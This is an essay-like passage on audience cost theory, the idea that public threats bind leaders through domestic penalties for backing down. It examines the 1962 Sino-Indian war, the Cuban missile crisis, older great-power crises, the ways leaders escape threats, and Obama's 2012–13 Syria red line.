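The 1962 war between China and India looks more like lock-in. In September 1959 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his government's angry correspondence with China about their disputed border. Indians had not known about the dispute, and many were furious. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that the anger Nehru had aroused left him unable to compromise. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up a certain piece of territory, "I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India". In October 1962 China attacked and quickly drove the Indian forces back.

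Snyder and Borghard doubt that Nehru ever wanted to compromise. At the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had faded, he chose to send troops forward into positions that threatened a strategic Chinese road. He did this partly because he expected India to win a confrontation, and the public believed him. Snyder and Borghard also point out that he was the dominant figure in a country with one dominant party, and call his remark about losing office disingenuous.

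They are probably right about Nehru's preferences, since he took the most dangerous step without being pushed. But the remark's value as evidence depends heavily on interpretation. It is exactly what a leader bound by public opinion would say, and they discount it because of what they believe about his political strength.

Publishing the letters could also have bound Nehru in a way that a narrow definition of audience costs leaves out. Indians were angry because they thought China was stealing their land, not because they were worried about their prime minister's honesty. But what he had told them would still have made it harder for him to give way later.

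China's leaders showed little sign of recognizing any such constraint. Research based on transcripts of a 1959 Politburo meeting suggests that Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as proof that Nehru's government supported rebels in Tibet. He seems not to have understood that Indian newspapers could express views that weren't the government's.

### Cuba: the line Kennedy wished he had not drawn

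In late summer 1962, Republican senator Kenneth Keating was publicizing rumors of Soviet missiles in Cuba. On September 4, President Kennedy responded by warning publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive ground-to-ground missiles there. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that domestic politics had required the statement and that nobody seriously expected the Soviets to cross that red line.

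The warning came after Nikita Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles. On October 16 Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the missiles were in Cuba. He and a group of advisers known as the ExComm spent six days discussing how to respond. On October 22 Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, as a first step. Within a week, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

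Kennedy recorded many of the discussions, so historians know more about his reasoning than about almost any other leader's in a crisis. On October 16 he told his advisers that "last month I should have said" that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said the opposite, he thought the United States would run greater risks by doing nothing. This nearly meets Fearon's test, because Kennedy wished he had not made the threat.

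The remark does not make clear which audience Kennedy had in mind. Snyder and Borghard think he worried mainly about how the Soviet Union and America's allies would see him. Senator Richard Russell made a similar argument when he met Kennedy just before the October 22 speech. Russell reminded him of the president's repeated warnings to the Soviets and said that hesitating now would convince Khrushchev that Americans were afraid to fight.

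Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was clearly talking about American voters when he called the missiles "a domestic political problem" and said of the September statement, "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" He thought the statement obliged Kennedy to do something, but not to attack, and suggested that close surveillance, a blockade and a new warning against firing the missiles would be enough.

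Other remarks suggest that doing nothing would have been politically dangerous even without the September warning. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, asked in a note whether accepting the missiles might give the Republicans a majority in the House of Representatives. The day after the speech, Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. Neither mentioned the warning in that exchange. Even before anyone knew about the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba, though not war.

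The recordings suggest that Kennedy would probably have ordered at least a blockade even without the September warning. The warning probably made it harder for him to do nothing, but he already had strong reasons to respond. It did not lock him into a war. He worried about seeming too belligerent as well as too weak, and told McNamara that America's allies thought the United States "slightly demented" about Cuba. He was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey as long as the deal stayed secret, mainly so that the allies would not think him unreliable. Because he had never said what the response would be, he could keep his word with a blockade.

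The evidence that Khrushchev paid attention to Kennedy's audience costs is weaker still. He often talked about American politics but drew odd conclusions from it. Snyder and Borghard report that he expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections, by which time they would be ready to fire. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him well before the September warning that the missiles would cause "a political explosion" in America, and Khrushchev went ahead anyway. According to one of his aides, when Khrushchev later made a public demand for the missiles in Turkey, no one around him considered that publicity would make it harder for Kennedy to agree.

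Trachtenberg also thinks the Soviet leadership ignored the domestic pressures on Kennedy, although its more sophisticated officials understood them. Slantchev complains that Trachtenberg is inconsistent, because he dismisses Gromyko's concern about American opinion in 1962 but relies on a Russian ambassador's apparent lack of concern about British opinion in an earlier crisis. Gromyko's warning shows that a senior Soviet official could foresee trouble for Kennedy at home. But it came before Kennedy's public threat, so it was about how Americans would react to the missiles rather than to a broken promise.

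The records of the Cuban missile crisis also give some support to Gartzke and Lupu. In this crisis, which has the richest evidence, officials did discuss the domestic consequences of the president's earlier statements. Officials in other crises may have had similar discussions that nobody recorded.

### A dozen older crises

Trachtenberg's 2012 article, *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, covers a dozen crises between 1875 and 1962. He chose great-power crises that had a democracy on at least one side and ended without war, according to *Audience costs*, a set of course notes that quotes the article. They include the Czech crisis of 1938, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis. He found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them.

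Leaving out wars excludes the cases in which public threats would have done the most harm, because Fearon's model predicts that two leaders who both lock themselves in will fight.

The crises Trachtenberg did study also contain more support for the theory than his conclusion suggests. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence. Trachtenberg thinks he probably hoped the facts would calm people. Instead, politicians made such vehement speeches that Salisbury could no longer offer even minor concessions. Snyder and Borghard reply that the public was furious as soon as it heard of the French advance, and that hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing Salisbury. Slantchev thinks it matters little whether Salisbury meant to tie his hands, since the effect was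 the same.

Germany's experience was different in 1911, when it challenged France over Morocco. Its foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his bargaining position. Germany then accepted a settlement that many Germans found humiliating, and Trachtenberg agrees that the government suffered heavily for it. This looks like a large audience cost, but the prospect of it did not stop the government from backing down. The cost also arose even though the government did not depend on winning elections.

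Britain and Russia came close to war in 1878 over Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg argues that the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, would have fought if the terms were unsatisfactory and simply made this clear, without trying to tie his hands. Slantchev questions how Disraeli could have made it clear. The Russians needed to know how much they had to give up, and Disraeli had an incentive to exaggerate his demands, so even if he meant what he said, he still had to find a way to convince them.

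Schlesinger and Levy (2021) question whether leaders always know that audience costs exist. They studied the crisis of 1863–64 over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies claimed by both Danes and Germans. In July 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark's independence would not have to fight Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria invaded the following year, and Britain stayed out.

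Parliament promptly debated whether to censure the government, but voters returned Palmerston to office in 1865, partly because he had been popular before the crisis. After his death Lord Russell, a longtime hawk, became prime minister and soon adopted a policy of non-intervention. Schlesinger and Levy suggest that leaders may have to learn about audience costs. A leader who hasn't yet learned will make careless threats, since the prospect of punishment cannot deter a bluff if the leader does not foresee it. Russell's later caution is what one would expect from someone who had seen how much trouble an empty threat could cause.

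*Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) covers two later examples. Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy, despite his strong public language, did not consider himself bound to do whatever it took to prevent South Vietnam's defeat. Bronwyn Lewis argues that Richard Nixon, who had made similar pledges, wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse.

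Kennedy's case is less certain than Nixon's, because he died before he had to choose. Richard Betts, one of the commentators, was only half convinced about either president, since planning to leave without victory is different from planning to accept defeat. If Lewis is right, Nixon did not feel bound to save South Vietnam, but his wish for an interval suggests he expected to be blamed for its fall. Voters might have blamed him for losing the war even if he had never made a pledge.

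### Where the two sides really disagree

Some of this dispute is about definitions. Snyder and Borghard count only the penalty for failing to carry out a threat, which is close to what Kertzer and Brutger call an inconsistency cost. Fearon's test includes anything that makes a leader wish he had kept quiet. Eden's regret could count as an audience cost under Fearon's test but not under Snyder and Borghard's definition. The narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a threat binds, but it leaves out cases where a leader's public stance makes people more hawkish and so makes compromise harder, as may have happened at Fashoda.

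The two sides also disagree about what the theory claims. Trachtenberg treats it as a theory about democracies. Slantchev replies that Fearon's model does not include democracy, and that Fearon offered the idea that democracies have an advantage only as a plausible working hypothesis. Slantchev therefore counts the political damage Kiderlen's government suffered in 1911 as evidence for the theory.

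They almost entirely agree that leaders in serious crises seldom make clear threats that commit them to something they would not otherwise do. Slantchev largely accepts this, though he notes that leaders cannot always keep a dispute secret or control public opinion.

Scholars do disagree about whether rivals recognize a leader's domestic constraints, and the critics of audience cost theory have the better evidence. Nasser, Mao and Khrushchev all seem to have misread or ignored the kind of domestic pressure that, according to the theory, should have impressed them. Trachtenberg argues that rivals ignore public commitments even though leaders avoid making them. Slantchev thinks this makes sense only if the rivals are remarkably dense, but both can be true, because a leader can fear voters whom a foreign autocrat barely thinks about.

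Nobody has established how many bluffs audience costs have prevented. Crisis databases don't record threats that a president considered but decided not to make. Historians could look for such decisions in cabinet minutes and drafts of speeches, but Gartzke and Lupu point out that neither Trachtenberg nor Snyder and Borghard examined cases in which leaders discussed creating audience costs and decided against it.

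## How leaders leave a threat without open retreat

In his 1962 warning about Cuba, Kennedy named the forbidden weapons precisely, so he could hardly deny that the warning covered the Soviet missiles. But he did not specify how he would respond, so a blockade was enough to keep his word.

A threat consists of a trigger (the forbidden act) and a response. A leader who does not want to carry it out can look for a loophole in either part, or argue that the response no longer makes sense or is someone else's decision. If people at home accept the argument, the audience cost shrinks.

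### Seven ways out

| Exit | What the leader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Leaves the trigger or the response unclear when making the threat | Warns of "grave consequences" |
| Denial | Says that the threat did not cover the rival's act | Says that the missiles are not offensive ones |
| New information | Admits the crossing, but says that facts learned since make the response unwise | Cites fresh intelligence against intervening |
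| Claimed fulfillment | Says that a minor response was the threatened one | Presents an Olympic boycott as the promised punishment |
| Substitution | Openly does something other than the threatened response | Imposes sanctions after threatening air strikes |
| Postponement | Promises to act later | Announces a larger defense budget |
| Delegation | Lets another body decide | Defers to an ally, a court or a legislature |

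A leader who denies that a red line was crossed redefines the line only if the denial changes what people had taken it to mean. A leader who disputes the facts, for instance by saying that the rival never launched a missile, hasn't redefined the line, even if the claim is false.

A leader can admit that the rival crossed the line but cite new information as the reason for not responding. This is still open retreat, but the excuse may remove most of the penalty.

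Claimed fulfillment and substitution can involve the same act. A president who threatened air strikes and then imposes sanctions can say "this is what I meant," which is claimed fulfillment, or "I have found a better tool," which is substitution. The first statement may be a lie that opponents can expose, while making the second means admitting a change of course.

A leader who postpones action leaves the threat in place, so they may face the same choice again and risk breaking their word a second time. Handing the decision to another body lets the leader share the blame for inaction, but that body may vote to act.

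Leaders choose vague wording before the rival acts, unlike the other ways of leaving a threat. Trager and Vavreck found that presidents can change the size of audience costs through rhetoric alone, so a leader has some choice about how firmly to commit.

Leaders mostly seem to word their threats in ways that keep their options open. Snyder and Borghard report that in the crises Glenn Snyder and Diesing studied, warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of explicit military action. One reason was that an explicit threat also puts the rival's honor at stake, which makes it harder for the rival to give way. Eisenhower and Dulles left themselves a loophole when they promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Pure bluffs were extremely rare, and leaders kept them ambiguous, as Germany did when it threatened France over Morocco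 in 1905.

Snyder and Diesing also listed the excuses leaders can make afterward. Besides those in the table, a leader can say that the rival's concessions on another matter have removed the need to act, or that the case is too unusual to set a precedent. A leader can also claim to be following a rule rather than yielding to pressure, for example by accepting the result of a plebiscite.

These excuses do not always work. In 1911 Germany could point to the territory in central Africa it received for giving way over Morocco, but the government was still criticized at home. In 1956 Eden could say he was deferring to Eisenhower over Suez, but the United States was visibly putting pressure on the pound.

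### What an excuse saves

New information is the excuse whose effect has been measured most clearly. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz 2012) reports a survey experiment in which some participants read that the president had backed down from a threat after receiving new information. Of these, 39% approved of the president, compared with 33% for a president who had never become involved. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an audience cost when the president had this excuse.

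Levy and colleagues reused this wording, telling some participants that new information suggested involvement was not in America's interests and that military experts agreed. This excuse raised approval from 29% to 65% for a president who backed out, 14 points higher than for one who had promised to stay out and did. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Either one reduced the penalty for backing out, and new intelligence helped slightly more.

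A real president would probably gain less. The participants read as fact that the information existed and that the experts agreed, whereas voters would hear this from the president and hear the opposition dispute it. Suppose that approval is 65% among people who believe the excuse and 29% among those who don't. About 61% of the public would then have to believe it for the president to match the 51% approval of a president who stayed out. If only a third believe it, approval is 41%, and a little under half of the original penalty remains.

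The excuse seems to work so well because a president who changes course after learning something looks competent. Levy and colleagues note that in Levendusky and Horowitz's study, people's views of the leader's competence strongly affected whether they punished a retreat. This fits Nomikos and Sambanis's suspicion that voters mainly punish apparent incompetence.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in July and August 2021, supports the same conclusion. It again found a penalty for backing out of a threat, but none for promising to stay out of a war and then joining it. The original 12-point penalty for breaking that promise had been some of the best evidence that people dislike inconsistency itself, and that evidence now looks weaker. If people care less about consistency than the first experiment suggested, leaders who retreat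 may only need to persuade them that the retreat was wise, without showing that their words and deeds match.

Evers and colleagues tested a much thinner excuse, that backing down was "in America's interest". They ran their experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and varied whether participants read about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". The excuse reduced the audience cost for both Trump and Obama. Even Democrats accepted it from Trump, despite doubting his credibility.

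This result is more of a problem for the theory than the one about new information, because leaders can appeal to the national interest at any time, even without new facts. But the excuse only reduced the penalty, and the survey stories included no opponent asking why the threat had been in the national interest a month earlier.

A president's own supporters do not seem to be more forgiving when the president backs down. Evers and colleagues, who like Levendusky and Horowitz studied partisanship, found that even Trump faced equal audience costs from Republicans and Democrats. Supporters may still help in real life by repeating the president's excuse until others believe it.

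### Doing something smaller

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, observed that leaders who don't carry out a threat often take a smaller step instead, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military force. He called this "backing up" and found that it reduces the audience cost. The usual experiments, in which the leader does nothing, therefore overstate the penalty for a leader with a respectable smaller response available.

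Sanctions that relieve pressure at home may weaken later threats. *Signals or substitutes?*, a Stanford dissertation, argues that choosing sanctions undermines threats of force. Governments use sanctions in many minor disputes where force would be excessive, so imposing them is weak evidence of resolve. Leaders who are unwilling to fight can also use them to satisfy people who want the government to "do something". A rival should also expect the most determined leaders to threaten force from the start, and therefore doubt those who begin with sanctions.

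A smaller response can still help to deter a rival if the leader would otherwise do nothing, but it weakens the threat if it replaces force. In an invented example, a rival would gain 20 by crossing a line, and would lose 60 from air strikes or 10 from sanctions. If the only alternative to strikes is doing nothing, the rival holds back when it thinks strikes are more than 33% likely. If the alternative is sanctions, any chance of strikes above 20% is enough, because the rival will be punished in any case. But if sanctions are so acceptable at home that the chance of strikes falls from 40% to 15%, the rival's expected loss is only 17.5, which is less than its gain of 20, so it crosses a line it would otherwise have respected.

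### When the rival opens the door

A rival can influence how voters judge a leader's retreat. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) identifies three ways to do this: making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, and presenting the dispute in terms of what is right (normative framing). In Quek's experiments, these strategies reduced both the audience costs of backing down and the damage people expected it to do to their country's reputation.

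An opponent's counterthreat can help a leader back down, perhaps because it makes war look more dangerous and giving way seem prudent. This is the most surprising effect, since a counterthreat might be expected to make retreat more humiliating. Reassurance from the opponent makes giving way seem less harmful. In 1962, for example, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, which let Khrushchev say that he had protected the island.

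A rival has good reason to help a leader back down, since a leader who cannot retreat may fight. But the rival may be lying. Snyder and Borghard give the example of Hitler, who helped others play down a setback by assuring them that his demand was his last.

### Threats and responses that voters never see

A leader who makes a threat in private can drop it without facing any audience cost, because voters never knew about it. By the logic of tying hands, such a threat should also persuade nobody. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) uses a formal model to show that it may work anyway, because the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience and can give way more easily if that audience doesn't know about the threat.

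Suppose the rival would lose 24 in a war, 10 by giving way to a private threat, and 18 by giving way to a public one, because its leader would be humiliated at home. The rival will then yield to a public threat only if it thinks war is at least 75% likely if it refuses, but to a private threat if it thinks war is at least 42% likely. A private threat that the rival thinks is 50% likely to be genuine is therefore enough to make it yield, just as a public threat it is sure about would be.

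Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt pressed Britain hard in private, and in 1903 a tribunal decided mostly in America's favor. Delegating the decision to a tribunal also protected the British government, which could say it was accepting a legal judgment.

Evidence from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 suggests that governments listen to private statements. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), Katagiri and Min used machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents, including Soviet statements and the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions affected those judgments most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were harder to interpret amid everything else officials said in public. These signals came from an autocracy, so an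 American president's public statements might carry more weight in Moscow than Khrushchev's did in Washington.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely countries were to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect.

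Leaders can also hide what happens after the threat. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that states intervene covertly in wars, and keep quiet about one another's interventions, to prevent escalation. Goddard (2020) explains in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* that secrecy keeps hawkish citizens from pushing for more aggressive action and lets a state signal to the other side that its intervention will stay limited.

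An estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel secretly took part in the air war over Korea, and fought in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. American intelligence soon found out, but, according to Lawfare, the US government kept the secret until it declassified many documents half a century later. If the American public had known that Soviet pilots were shooting at American pilots, it might have demanded a wider war. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, notes that avoiding such demands left both governments room to maneuver.

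According to one review in the roundtable, Carson's explanation fits both what happened and why in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. But another reviewer, Reiter, noted that a large force is hard to hide, so China had to enter the Korean War openly if it wanted to drive American troops off the peninsula. Weeks, also a reviewer, warned that voters who discover a secret intervention may feel that their leader evaded democratic checks, even if they would have supported the policy.

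A leader who has drawn a public red line can let a rival cross it without an audience cost if voters can't see the crossing. When voters can see it, a covert response does little to protect the leader at home, because the leader appears to have done nothing. The leader would have to hint at the response, which gives up some of the secrecy. A leader who covertly sabotages a rival's AI project could face this problem.

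### What an exit costs in credibility

If voters so readily accept excuses, a rival can presumably foresee this. Snyder and Borghard argue that an ambiguous threat may give less bargaining advantage if the rival foresees the loophole. In the extreme case, their argument would mean that a threat with a loophole gives no bargaining advantage.

We can check this by extending the earlier example of the North Korean missile test to 200 possible presidents. Of these, 60 would fight and always make the threat. The other 140 would be bluffing. Their gains from a bluff are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and each makes the threat only if the gain is larger than the expected penalty for retreat.

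| Expected penalty for retreat | Bluffers who make the threat | Chance that a threat is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 35 | 63% |
| 10 | 70 | 46% |
| 5 | 105 | 36% |
| 0 | 140 | 30% |

An exit makes a threat worthless only if it removes the whole penalty for backing down. A partial exit gives the leader more freedom but makes the threat less credible, especially for leaders whom rivals believe most. Reducing the penalty from 20 to 15 lowers a leader's credibility by 37 points, while reducing it from 5 to 0 lowers it by only 6. A leader whose audience would punish retreat severely should therefore be wary of leaving even a small loophole, while one whose threats already have little credibility has little reason to avoid it.

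These figures assume the rival foresees the exit. If it doesn't, the threat is as credible as one with a penalty of 10 for backing down, even though the leader expects a penalty of only 5. This advantage should fade as rivals see the leader reuse the excuse.

An exit also weakens a threat's credibility less if the leader can use it only occasionally. Suppose convincing new information turns up in one crisis out of five and removes the penalty completely. The average penalty falls from 10 to 8, and the chance that a threat is genuine falls from 46% to about 42%. That loss is small compared with the benefit of being able to avoid a war that new evidence shows to be a mistake. An all-purpose excuse like the national interest weakens credibility more because every bluffer can count on it.

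Leaders can be vague about a threat's trigger, the response or both. If they name the trigger but leave the response open, as Kennedy did, the rival knows which act they care about and that doing nothing would embarrass them. Such a threat may deter a rival who would suffer from a blockade or sanctions, but it should do little to deter one who fears only an invasion.

Vagueness can also help by making it easier for the rival to yield. Like a private threat, a vague warning can avoid challenging the rival's honor, so it can succeed with less credibility than an ultimatum needs. But the rival may reason that a leader who meant to fight would have said so, much as *Signals or substitutes?* argues about sanctions. This inference is weaker when the leader has another obvious reason to be vague, such as an ally who might treat a clear promise as permission to start a war.

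If both parts are vague, the leader keeps complete freedom, and the rival learns little more than that the leader is displeased.

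## Obama's red line on Syrian chemical weapons

President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria was vague about what would trigger a U.S. response and what that response would be. Over the next 13 months, his administration reinterpreted the condition, questioned whether Syria had met it, announced plans for a military strike, asked Congress to decide, and then accepted a disarmament deal instead. Commentators still bring up the episode when a president threatens force.

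### What Obama said

By August 2012 the Syrian civil war was 17 months old, and President Bashar al-Assad's army was struggling in the north. In July a Syrian government spokesman had seemed to confirm for the first time that the country had chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the US military had reportedly finished initial plans to secure the weapons if the government collapsed. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria at the time, recalls in *Obama’s hesitation in Syria* that intelligence reports of the government moving the weapons were already arriving in mid-2012.

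On August 20 a reporter asked Obama whether he might use the military, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. Obama replied that he had not ordered any military engagement, but that such weapons must not fall into "the hands of the wrong people", as PolitiFact quotes him. He said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his "calculus". He then promised "enormous consequences" if the weapons were moved or used.

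Obama's red line therefore covered moving or using chemical weapons, with a loose condition about quantity, and left the response almost entirely open. Many people nonetheless took it as a threat of war. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described the use or movement of the weapons by Assad's forces as a red line for US military intervention.

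Officials almost immediately gave a narrower account of the red line on moving chemical weapons. The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* reports that they did not mind Syria moving the weapons to secure them, but did object to large movements that left them vulnerable to capture. The next day a White House spokesman spoke of "any use or proliferation". Central Maine's fact-check *I didn’t set a red line. The world set a red line*, which quotes him, also cites a New York Times report that the phrase "red line" had surprised some of Obama's advisers, who wished they could take it back.

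Obama drew his red line 11 weeks before an election. Syria came up 28 times in his October foreign policy debate with Mitt Romney. Obama held his own, according to *Where the red line came from*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner. Like Kennedy's warning about Cuba, his threat may have been useful at home whether or not Assad heeded it.

### "Moving around" becomes "proliferation"

In early December 2012, the media reported that Syria was moving chemical weapons and preparing some for use in battle. Obama responded on December 3 with a new warning, which did not mention moving the weapons. If Assad used them, Obama said, "there will be consequences, and you will be held accountable".

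The White House denied that anything had changed. In a New York Times article, *Syria's Chemical Weapons Moves Lead U.S. to Be Flexible* (2012), National Security Council spokesman Tommy Vietor is quoted as saying that "moving around" meant proliferation, such as letting the militant group Hezbollah obtain the material.

This reading had some basis in what was said in August. The reporter had asked about safekeeping, Obama had worried about the weapons reaching the wrong people, and his spokesman had used the word "proliferation" a day later. But Obama had also promised consequences for "movement on the chemical weapons front", without adding that the weapons had to change hands. A listener in August would reasonably have thought that this covered arming bombs with nerve gas. The White House therefore redefined the red line in December, though it did not invent the narrow reading on the spot.

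An administration official told the Times that "we're kind of boxed in", because Obama's credibility was at stake but his options were limited. Securing Syria's chemical weapons would reportedly have taken 75,000 ground troops.

Borghard and Snyder, two of the main critics of audience cost theory, saw the case as confirming their doubts. In *Evading Invasion*, a blog post from that December, they listed the theory's predictions. The August threat should have deterred Assad. If it failed, Obama should have carried it out. If he didn't, voters should have punished him for inconsistency. The first two predictions had already failed, and Borghard and Snyder expected the third to fail too, because Americans did not want a war in Syria and cared more about policy than consistency. They also argued that even if audience costs existed, a president could escape them with word games.

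The first failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Syria was apparently moving its chemical weapons before Obama spoke. On that point, he was asking Assad to stop doing something, which is harder than deterring him from starting.

Some people did notice the change of wording. Within days, hostile commentators such as the conservative blog Hot Air, in *NYT* (2012), seized on the Times report. Borghard and Snyder wondered whether the Times would have been so alert if it had not already favored intervention. Still, the redefinition worked well in the long run. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) pointed out that by August 2013 the media had simplified the line to the use of chemical weapons. Later critics have mostly accused Obama of letting Assad use the weapons, rarely of letting him move them.

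In August, Obama's red line covered moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. In December he dropped movement from the line and called the use of chemical weapons "totally unacceptable", without setting a minimum amount, which made a small attack harder to overlook.

### The attacks that brought no strike

Intelligence agencies reported chemical attacks in December 2012 and March 2013, and in April the administration told senators it believed the Syrian government had used chemical weapons "on a small scale".

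Obama accepted that someone had used chemical weapons but said he did not know who, when or how. Before acting, he wanted a chain of custody, a record of how the samples had passed from the victims to the laboratory. In remarks quoted by the US government's broadcaster, VOA, he warned that the United States might be unable to rally other countries if it rushed to judgment.

By asking for more evidence, Obama was questioning the facts rather than redefining the red line. That was reasonable for an American president ten years after the invasion of Iraq, which the United States had justified with false claims about chemical weapons. But it could only delay the decision. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. It promised the rebels military aid but did not use American force, as most people had imagined it would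 when Obama warned of "enormous consequences".

In May, before the Ghouta massacre, Rothkopf (2013) called the original phrase a self-inflicted wound in *Red-Line Follies*. An undated Heritage Foundation commentary, *Barack Obama's Syrian 'Red Line' Comes Back to Trip Him*, argued that the president had trapped himself between backing a rebellion increasingly dominated by radical Islamists and ignoring the growing evidence that Assad had crossed the red line.

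### Ghouta and the turn to Congress

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at more than 1,400, including over 400 children. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, says the attack killed many hundreds and was the deadliest chemical attack since Saddam Hussein gassed Iraqi Kurds at Halabja in 1988. Assad denied responsibility but offered no convincing alternative explanation.

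This time the attack was too large and the evidence too strong to dismiss, and Obama prepared limited air strikes. On August 29 the British Parliament voted 285 to 272 against joining them. *Syria, Threats of Force, and Constitutional War Powers* (2013), a legal essay, describes what Obama announced two days later. He had decided that the United States should strike, and he would ask Congress to authorize it, although he insisted that he did not need its permission.

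A no vote in Congress would have given Obama a way to back down, which he could hardly have done after a yes vote. He seems to have wanted a yes. His aides gave classified briefings to about 185 members of Congress, according to a White House press briefing, and he argued that the credibility of America and of Congress was at stake.

Obama also tried to share responsibility for the threat. "I didn't set a red line," he said in early September. "The world set a red line." He meant the international ban on chemical weapons. Harold Koh, who had been the State Department's top lawyer until that January, agreed in Just Security that international law had drawn the line almost a century earlier. But Koh faulted Obama for not saying so sooner, and for failing since August 2012 to get congressional leaders and allies to commit publicly to enforcing it. If he had, members of Congress would have had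 their own commitments to honor, rather than only the president's.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the strikes by 10 votes to 7, but many lawmakers met angry opposition in their home districts. Neither the full Senate nor the House ever voted on the strikes.

### Whether the threat produced the disarmament deal

On September 9 Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid a strike by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea at once. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and on September 14 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 metric tons of them. The last of the declared stockpile left the country in June 2014.

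Obama credited this opening partly to "the credible threat of U.S. military force" in his *Weekly Address* (2013). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports him. Syria had stayed outside the treaty for decades and joined within weeks after he announced plans for a strike. Nobody has offered a better explanation. Russia may have acted mainly to stop an American attack on its ally, but that would also have been a response to the threat.

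Even a small chance of an American strike may have been enough to make Assad agree to give up his chemical weapons. Congress seemed likely to vote against strikes, but Obama had never promised to obey such a vote. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the weapons was worth 10 to Assad and that strikes would have done him 50 in damage. He should then have given the weapons up if he thought the chance of strikes was above one in five, even though most observers in Washington expected no strikes.

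Obama's threat of late August 2013, backed by warships, probably persuaded Assad to accept the deal. His red line of August 2012 had failed to prevent the attack, and it helped bring about the deal only if Obama would not have threatened the strike without it. The deal covered only what Syria declared and did not require it to give up chlorine, which has civilian uses.

Obama's response is best described as substitution. He never carried out the strike he announced on August 31, and many people saw this as open retreat. But in 2012 he had promised only consequences, not a strike specifically, and losing its declared chemical arsenal was a larger consequence for Syria than a few nights of bombing would have been. He accepted this substitute, however, after his preferred response had run into trouble.

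### What it cost Obama at home

More Americans opposed air strikes than favored them, by 48% to 29% in a Pew survey just after Obama turned to Congress. A week later, after he had spent days arguing for the strikes, opposition had risen to 63%. When he put them on hold to pursue the Russian proposal, 67% approved of the decision and 23% disapproved.

Yet other polls that month found that more people disapproved than approved of how Obama was handling Syria. Some may have resented the broken threat, some may have disliked his threatening to bomb Syria at all (a belligerence cost), and others may have thought he looked indecisive. The polls cannot separate these groups, because nobody asked how people would have felt about a president who had never drawn a red line.

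Without relying on a poll, Fearon wrote in The Monkey Cage on September 7, 2013 that Obama's inaction earlier that year had obviously done him some political damage at home already, and that he would suffer more if he did not follow through. Nine months earlier, Borghard and Snyder had predicted that Obama would face no significant punishment for redefining the red line that December. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Fearon claimed only that there was some damage, and he was writing about a later and much more visible failure.

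Fearon is probably right that Obama incurred some audience cost. Obama took steady criticism that he could have avoided by answering the reporter differently, and his advisers had regretted the phrase long before Ghouta. But the polls better support Borghard and Snyder's view that the cost was small, since Obama's handling of the crisis was most popular when he stopped short of using force.

A syndicated column in The Inter-Mountain (2026), a West Virginia newspaper, makes the much stronger claim that Obama's presidency "never recovered". His approval did fall that autumn, but a government shutdown and the disastrous launch of his health insurance website came within weeks, and either is a more likely cause.

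The damage lasted longer among politicians. In *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*, Zakaria quotes Donald Trump calling the episode "a disaster" and Marco Rubio, then a senator, describing "generational and reputational damage". But Trump had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria, and Rubio had voted against the proposed strikes in the Senate committee because he doubted they would work.

Snyder and Borghard looked for historical cases in which an audience opposed military action and then punished a leader for not taking it. Trump and Rubio come close to this description, but they were political opponents who would have criticized Obama whatever he did, so their complaints are poor evidence about ordinary voters. The complaints do suggest that opponents can use a broken threat to attack a president for staying out of a war they did not want either.

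### How close the line came to binding him

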